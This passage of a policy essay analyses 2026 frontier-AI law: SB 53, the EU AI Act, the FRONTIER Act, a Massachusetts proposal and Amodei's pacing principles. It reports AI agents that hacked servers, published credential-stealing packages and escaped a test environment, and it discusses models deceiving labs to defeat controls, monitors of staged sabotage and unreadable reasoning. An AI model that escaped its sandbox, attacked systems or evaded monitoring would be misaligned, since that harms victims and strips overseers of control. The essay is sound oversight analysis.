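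From May to August, the lab sends both states its quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A summary may include whether the lab's monitors can still follow the model's reasoning, but only if the lab has studied this. European officials may have to wait until launch for this information. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites the view that the act's duties apply throughout the development of a model intended for Europe, although the Commission cannot enforce them until the lab launches it.

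In July, agents running on the model break into another company's servers during a test and cause $5 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The lab would have to report the break-in only if the model had deceived the lab to defeat its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The code is broader and covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days. But the lab could argue that the AI Act does not yet apply, since the model is not on the market.

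In September, the lab publishes a system card that satisfies both states' laws. The card must summarise the catastrophic risks the lab assessed, but need not mention loops or include a monitorability score. The AI Office receives the fuller Model Report, which describes the design and any loss of readability. European officials would know about the loops, but rivals, customers and American regulators might not. As a signatory, OpenAI would have had to give the AI Office such a description of Astra once it offered that model in the EU.

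In November, the lab triples the number of loops without retraining the model. American law requires a new release report if this makes a "substantially modified" version. The lab's own framework explains how the lab decides what counts as substantial, so the lab could have chosen criteria that exclude this change. In Europe, the lab would have to update its Model Report if the extra loops materially changed the risk.

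The lab would never have to publish the model's opaque serial depth or let anyone verify it. The European report comes closest to the disclosure that Redwood Research proposed after the Astra leak, but rivals could not read it, so it would not reassure them.

### What the first year of enforcement has shown

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of these laws, but SB 53 did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is also unclear whether the research model that OpenAI mainly blamed had passed the 10²⁶ threshold. Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers a loss of control like this one.

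OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. The act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind companies or courts. The research model was also never meant for release. OpenAI's duty to report was stronger because the attack also involved agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released on 9 July, two days before the breach.

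Other incidents suggest that regulators cannot count on hearing about every attack. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health website in June. Despite the report on the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of that attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

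The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier lab or recalled a model. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a case under SB 53 either, though the law is less than a year old and many of the reports it requires are confidential.

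Staffing will limit what the AI Office can do. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A thorough programme of twice-yearly visits to five labs might need only about 13 full-time reviewers, but the unit also has many other models and risks to examine, and it competes with the labs for the same experts.

### Have the laws changed what labs publish?

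The Future of Life Institute noticed fuller safety frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which is the best evidence of a change in what labs disclose. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. A company could previously ignore criticism for not publishing a framework, but it now risks a penalty.

There is less evidence of the law's effect on system cards. SB 53 would have forbidden a delay like Google's in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, and labs now publish cards more regularly. But critics and customers were already pushing labs to do this, so the law may only have reinforced a practice that was returning anyway.

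Nothing suggests that American law caused labs to publish more about monitorability. OpenAI's long discussion of it in Astra's system card went well beyond what SB 53 requires. The European code may have encouraged OpenAI to collect the results, some of which it would have needed for its Model Report, but the company had promoted this research before the code existed. More public evidence is due in 2027, when California must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports.

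### A promise that a lab can rewrite

SB 53 fines a large lab for breaking its own safety framework. This does not fully solve the problem of voluntary promises, because the lab writes the framework and can change it without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the lab must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose a lab promises in its framework not to release a model unless its monitors catch at least 90% of staged sabotage, but they catch only 80% with a new model. If the lab releases the model anyway, it has broken its framework and could face a penalty. If it lowers the threshold to 75% the day before the release, it has arguably complied, and it might not have to publish the new threshold until almost a month after the release. A prosecutor could argue that leaving the old promise on the website was misleading, but that argument would no longer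 apply once the lab published the change.

A lab may not need to rewrite its framework if the framework already lets it relax safeguards when a rival does. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. Readers might then assume those promises are legally enforceable, when only the more cautious compliance document is.

The duty still has some value because a lab must either follow its framework or publicly explain why it changed it. Critics, customers and employees can then respond. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that froze today's frameworks might stop labs from replacing poor tests with better ones.

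But enforcing promises also gives labs a reason to promise less. A commitment to use "appropriate monitoring" is harder to break than a precise threshold, and harder for a prosecutor to check. New York will require labs to describe their practices "in detail", which should help a little. Illinois's auditors will check whether a lab substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. Like the certifiers in the chemical industry, they might approve a lab that carefully followed an easy rule.

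Labs gain less from rewriting their frameworks under the EU's approach, because the AI Act itself requires them to assess and reduce systemic risk. A lab that lowers its threshold from 90% to 75% must still be able to defend the result. The code lets the lab propose what counts as an acceptable risk, but the AI Office can disagree and the Commission can demand stronger safeguards. Neither appears to have publicly challenged a lab's judgement this way yet.

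## Would stronger rules stop the race, and what speaks against them?

The laws in force mostly require labs to describe their own precautions. Stronger rules would let someone else decide whether those precautions are good enough. Several labs and lawmakers proposed such rules during 2026, but Congress had passed none by early December.

### What the labs have proposed

In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws because it was not yet clear which dangers a stricter law should target. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the dangers were clear enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models much as the FAA regulates airliners. Models above a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other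 three. If the tests found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

The Hugging Face attack came a month later. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing down because of the attack and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He proposed three steps. Labs would give embedded evaluators from outside the company access similar to an employee's, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

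On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for American legislation:

1. Labs assess the risks, including whether they can monitor the model, each time they start training a frontier model or using a new one internally. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
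4. A lab waits, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government paces the frontier by holding back models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have caught up.

In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. By November, he also wanted it to be able to block training and internal use, which would cover research models like the one OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face attack.

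The waiting period addresses a race inside the labs. A lab that uses its newest model to develop the next one gets ahead faster, but has less time to find out whether the newest model can be trusted. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay fully automated AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Labs could keep using their older models while they waited, which is probably why a wait for each new model would not add up to a longer delay.

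Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland expects that keeping to it would delay automated research by about two weeks. He estimates that the six-week delay in training that Anthropic announced the same day would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule about internal use could matter more than a training pause that gets more attention.

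OpenAI first supported a federal requirement for outside audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had called for enforceable safety standards earlier that month. Google DeepMind's plan is the standards body Hassabis proposed, whose requirements frontier models would eventually have to meet before release in the United States. All three labs therefore accept outside checks in principle, but they disagree about how often the checks should happen, who should run them and what should happen after a bad result.

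### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that OpenAI partly endorsed is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers of labs. Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
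|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does |
| Very large | Over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

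The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix several weaknesses of the state laws. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a lab could no longer lower its own thresholds as far as it liked. The bill would also count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. This rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, if one of the models involved was above the bill's threshold for frontier models.

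Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, a lab could save $10 million by skipping a disclosure and has a one-in-four chance of paying a penalty. At the maximum rate, the expected fine would exceed the savings if the violation lasted more than 40 days.

The verifiers would have access to unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether a lab had done enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weaker than it sounds, because it permits more danger as models become more valuable. For example, a model with benefits worth $100 billion would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, since the expected loss is $50 billion.

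Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab would not need approval before releasing a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The order would last 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and the Secretary could renew a 90-day order only after making a new finding. The biggest difference from airline safety is that a model could go on sale while its safety was in doubt, when an aircraft would be kept on the ground.

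In exchange for the federal rules, states would lose the power to set their own rules for frontier labs on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A draft that she and Obernolte released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the summary of the July bill mentions no time limit. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and would let Congress override the states only on the specific matters that a federal law already covers.

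In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a broader bill. It would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

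Bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will probably have to start again. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers and that their leaders want a bill. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto such a bill.

### A Massachusetts proposal that divides the labs

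Massachusetts might act sooner. In July its Senate added AI rules to an economic development bill. Independent organisations would assess leading labs' frontier models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, and the public would see the findings. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, contrasts this with Illinois's annual audit, which mainly checks whether a lab follows its own guidelines. The Massachusetts evaluators would judge a model's dangers independently of the lab's guidelines.

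The state could not use the findings to halt AI development. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reports in *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026) that the maximum fine would be $3 million and that the rules would apply only to labs with annual revenue above $500 million.

Anthropic supports the proposal and disagrees with OpenAI and Google about it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI prefers that states copy Illinois. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warns that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people.

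The point about different state rules is reasonable, since a lab might have to give similar evidence to several sets of reviewers. The warning about delay is less convincing, because the state could not hold a model back over a bad review. Any delay would have to come from the work of the review or from the lab's own reluctance to release a model that evaluators had just criticised, and the rule is largely meant to create that reluctance.

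The proposal may not become law. The House version of the bill has no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026) reported on 6 December in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that they still had not agreed. The bill will fail if they do not finish by 5 January, when the session ends.

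### What each kind of rule would change

Suppose two labs would both like to test each model for six weeks, but each could gain customers by testing for only two. If the law makes them publish their testing dates, everyone can see who has cut back. A lab may still cut back if its customers don't care, and the other lab will then know for certain that it has fallen behind. If the law requires six weeks of testing, neither lab can gain time this way, but they can still compete by making the testing less thorough, for example by giving testers a slow connection.

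| What labs must do | What it removes from the race | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Secret cuts in anything the report must cover | Open cuts, and cuts in anything the report leaves out |
| Undergo tests | Time gained by skipping the tests | Training a model to pass, and neglecting dangers that nobody tests for |
| Undergo audits | Quietly broken promises | Weaker promises, if labs write their own |
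| Get approval | Releasing a model first and fixing it later | Risky internal use, if only releases need approval |
| Wait before using a model in research | Rushing a new model into building the next | Work with older models, and with new ones just below the threshold |

Publication rules therefore help most in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, labs need a rule that removes the gain from cutting corners, such as compulsory tests or approval. Such rules also depend much more on the competence of the people who run them than publication rules do, as the certification of the 737 MAX showed.

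Combining audits with a legal minimum would work better than any single rule, because audits stop labs from breaking their promises and the minimum stops them from promising too little. The FRONTIER Act has both, but its strongest check, the verifier, judges each lab separately. If every lab took slightly more risk because its rivals had, each might still pass.

Officials who can block a model could also use that power against companies they dislike. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this a practical concern, and in June Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism. To limit this risk, the FRONTIER Act makes orders expire, requires the Secretary to justify them at a hearing, and then lets the lab go to court. Those safeguards help a lab that an official has singled out, but they don't stop an official from declining to act against a friendly lab.

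### Should the law protect readable reasoning?

None of these proposals sets a minimum level of monitorability. Amodei's first principle comes closest, because labs would have to assess the risks around monitoring before they trained a model or used it internally. The FRONTIER Act's list of subjects for a safety framework does not include readable reasoning. The Under Secretary might be able to add it, but the act would probably stop New York's new office from requiring labs to report on it.

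*Suspicious Minds* (2026), Winter and Cullen O'Keefe's article for the legal website Lawfare, argues that AI must not be made more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. The article points to the attacks of 2026, which were not limited to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini, for example, broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

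A court deciding whether a lab had been careless would want to know what the lab's agents were trying to do and whether the lab could have noticed in time. In the Hugging Face investigation, most of the evidence on both questions came from the agents' own writing. If the agents had reasoned in unreadable numbers, victims would have found it harder to prove that anyone was at fault. A lab could therefore escape blame by building a model whose reasoning cannot be read. Lawmakers could remove that advantage by requiring courts to presume that the lab was at fault in such cases, unless it shows otherwise.

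A ban on certain designs would be more direct. Its main advantage is that a lab can calculate opaque serial depth before it trains a model, but can measure monitorability only afterwards, when it has already spent the money. Rivals would also find a clear limit easier to trust than a promise to "consider" monitorability.

The case against a ban is that nobody yet knows which designs to forbid. A few loops may do little harm, the depth measure depends on what counts as readable, and a ban would not address the effects of better pretraining. Lawmakers might also forbid a design that researchers later find a better way to inspect.

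However, uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting. Suppose a one-year ban on deeply looped models would do 2 units of harm if the design turned out to be safe, and allowing the design would do 10 if it turned out to hide dangerous plans. If the chance of the bad outcome is *p*, the expected harm is 2(1 − *p*) from the ban and 10*p* from allowing the design, so the ban is better once *p* is above one-sixth. These numbers are invented, but wrongly allowing the design would probably do more harm than wrongly banning it, because a legislature can lift a ban more easily than an industry can abandon a design it has built its products around.

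That argument works only if the ban really is temporary. A sensible version would set the depth limit well above today's models, expire after a year or two unless the evidence supported renewing it, and exempt any lab that could show its deeper model was no harder to monitor. Shah and Dragan have argued for putting the burden of proof on the developer in this way. The exemption would also give labs a reason to fund the missing research.

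### Would the rules protect the biggest labs?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of attempting this. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar complaint about the labs' plans for a standards body. Karpf points out that Anthropic called for slower progress while preparing to sell shares and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

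A rule can burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million, or $15 million over three years. That is 0.3% of revenue for a lab with three-year revenue of $5 billion, but 30% for one that has just entered the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier with revenue of $50 million. But a lab in that tier has also spent at least $1 billion on AI, so the audit would add at most 1.5% to its spending, which would be annoying but would hardly keep it out of the market. A start-up below both thresholds would not need an audit.

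Anthropic has already promised to admit embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would be easier for it to comply with than for a rival that has to start from nothing. That gives Anthropic an advantage, but it does not make the rule a bad one. The labs' disagreement over Massachusetts is some evidence that they are not plotting together to shut out competitors. If strict reviews mainly protected the leaders, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed them too.

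Big labs might gain more from weak rules than from strict ones. They could support an audit that they all already pass, in exchange for a federal law that overrides tougher state rules. The usual remedy for regulatory capture, a high threshold that exempts small companies, does not help here because newcomers would lose little from such a deal, while the public would lose the chance of stricter rules. Independent rule-makers help more, and so does letting states go further than Congress.

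### What about China and open-weight models?

American rules do not bind a lab in China. If only the careful labs slow down, the careless ones may take the lead.

This objection is weak against disclosure rules but strong against long slowdowns. Publishing a system card hardly slows a lab. A fixed testing period delays every model by about the same amount, so it shortens a country's lead only once. If American labs are nine months ahead and a new rule adds six weeks to each release, their lead falls to seven and a half months and stays there. A rule that slowed their progress by a quarter would shorten their lead by about three months every year, leaving them with none after three years.

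Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. Mowshowitz agrees and notes that Amodei supports three bills on the subject, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Restrictions on China's access to chips would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, so Amodei, as its chief executive, is not a neutral judge of them.

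Lifland thinks Amodei asks for too little. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If the negotiations failed, he would continue as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei considers a pause impossible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian country might build powerful AI first.

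They do agree that talks would help. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small start that requires neither side to slow down. A natural next step would be for both countries to accept the same tests. Until then, an American rule could be written to become stricter once China adopts something comparable, which would give both governments a reason to act.

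Open-weight models need checks before release, because no later order can undo the release. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a significant change that may require a new risk assessment and a public report, but the lab would not need permission to publish. The bill also covers foreign developers that do business in the United States, but a company that posts its weights online and has no American staff or property might ignore the fines.

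### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

A published test result might show a rival how a lab made its model cheaper, or show an attacker which safeguard failed. Evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon might include some of the instructions for making one.

Confidential filing deals with most of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, labs could remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but verifiers would see the full records. The Under Secretary could set standards for how labs justify redactions, which might stop them from withholding information just because it is embarrassing. The Massachusetts proposal goes further towards openness by making evaluators' findings public.

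For faults that a lab can fix, the law could borrow a common practice from software security. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, say 90 days. The public eventually learns of the flaw, and the deadline stops the company from ignoring it.

Labs would still need to publish a few checked facts, such as a model's depth or the dates of its tests, because a report that rivals cannot see cannot reassure them.

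### Rules that age

Amodei warned about fixed rules in June, drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He wrote that when the company gave itself a rigid list of requirements, items that mattered very little could end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company policy like Anthropic's.

The FRONTIER Act would therefore leave most details to the Under Secretary, who would review the requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. A verifier could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. But the bill is less flexible about which labs it covers. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. Suppose labs need half as much computing power each year to train an equally capable model. After two years, a model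 as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ calculations would need only a quarter as many, and the law would no longer cover it. Letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds too would solve this.

Expiry dates also protect against outdated rules. They suit narrow measures, such as a ban on a particular design, where the evidence may soon change. They work less well for basic duties, because a deadlocked Congress could let the whole law lapse.

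Lifland would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research than have the government decide whether each model is safe enough, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed decisions. A limit on computing power is easier to check and enforce than a judgement about safety. But it would become outdated sooner and need regular revision, since researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

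### Looking for less and writing less down

A duty to report bad test results can discourage a lab from running tests. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that a test will reveal a serious fault. Finding the fault early would save the lab 2 units in repairs, but reporting it would lose the lab 10 units through delay and bad publicity. Running the test changes the lab's expected payoff by 0.3 × (2 − 10) = −2.4 units, so the lab is better off not running it.

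The law can change this by making the test compulsory, and this is a strong reason to prefer tests by outsiders to a duty to publish whatever the lab already knows. The law can also treat a lab more leniently for faults that it finds and reports itself. If the lab lost only 1 by reporting a fault, the test would be worth 0.3 × (2 − 1) = 0.3 and the lab would run it willingly.

Staff may also stop writing things down. An email raising concerns can become evidence in a lawsuit, and Amodei insists that obeying a safety law should not protect a lab from being sued. He has good reasons, since victims would otherwise bear the losses from a lab's carelessness, but labs will continue to see written doubts as a danger. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act needs records made at the time of a decision. Without these and truly independent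 verification, he thinks oversight begins too late. If labs had to record who approved a release, what evidence they had seen and who had objected, a missing record could itself be a violation.

A law that punished labs for alarming sentences in a model's chain of thought would encourage them to train their models not to produce them. A safer rule would penalise a lab for failing to act on such a sentence, or for making its model's reasoning harder to read, but not for the sentence itself.

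The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers some reason to record faults. If a model they approved fails to meet the standard, they can lose their licence unless they identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the lab failed to carry out. Verifiers might therefore list many minor complaints, mainly to protect themselves. But the lab hires the verifier, and a verifier that records every serious fault may find it harder to win the next contract.
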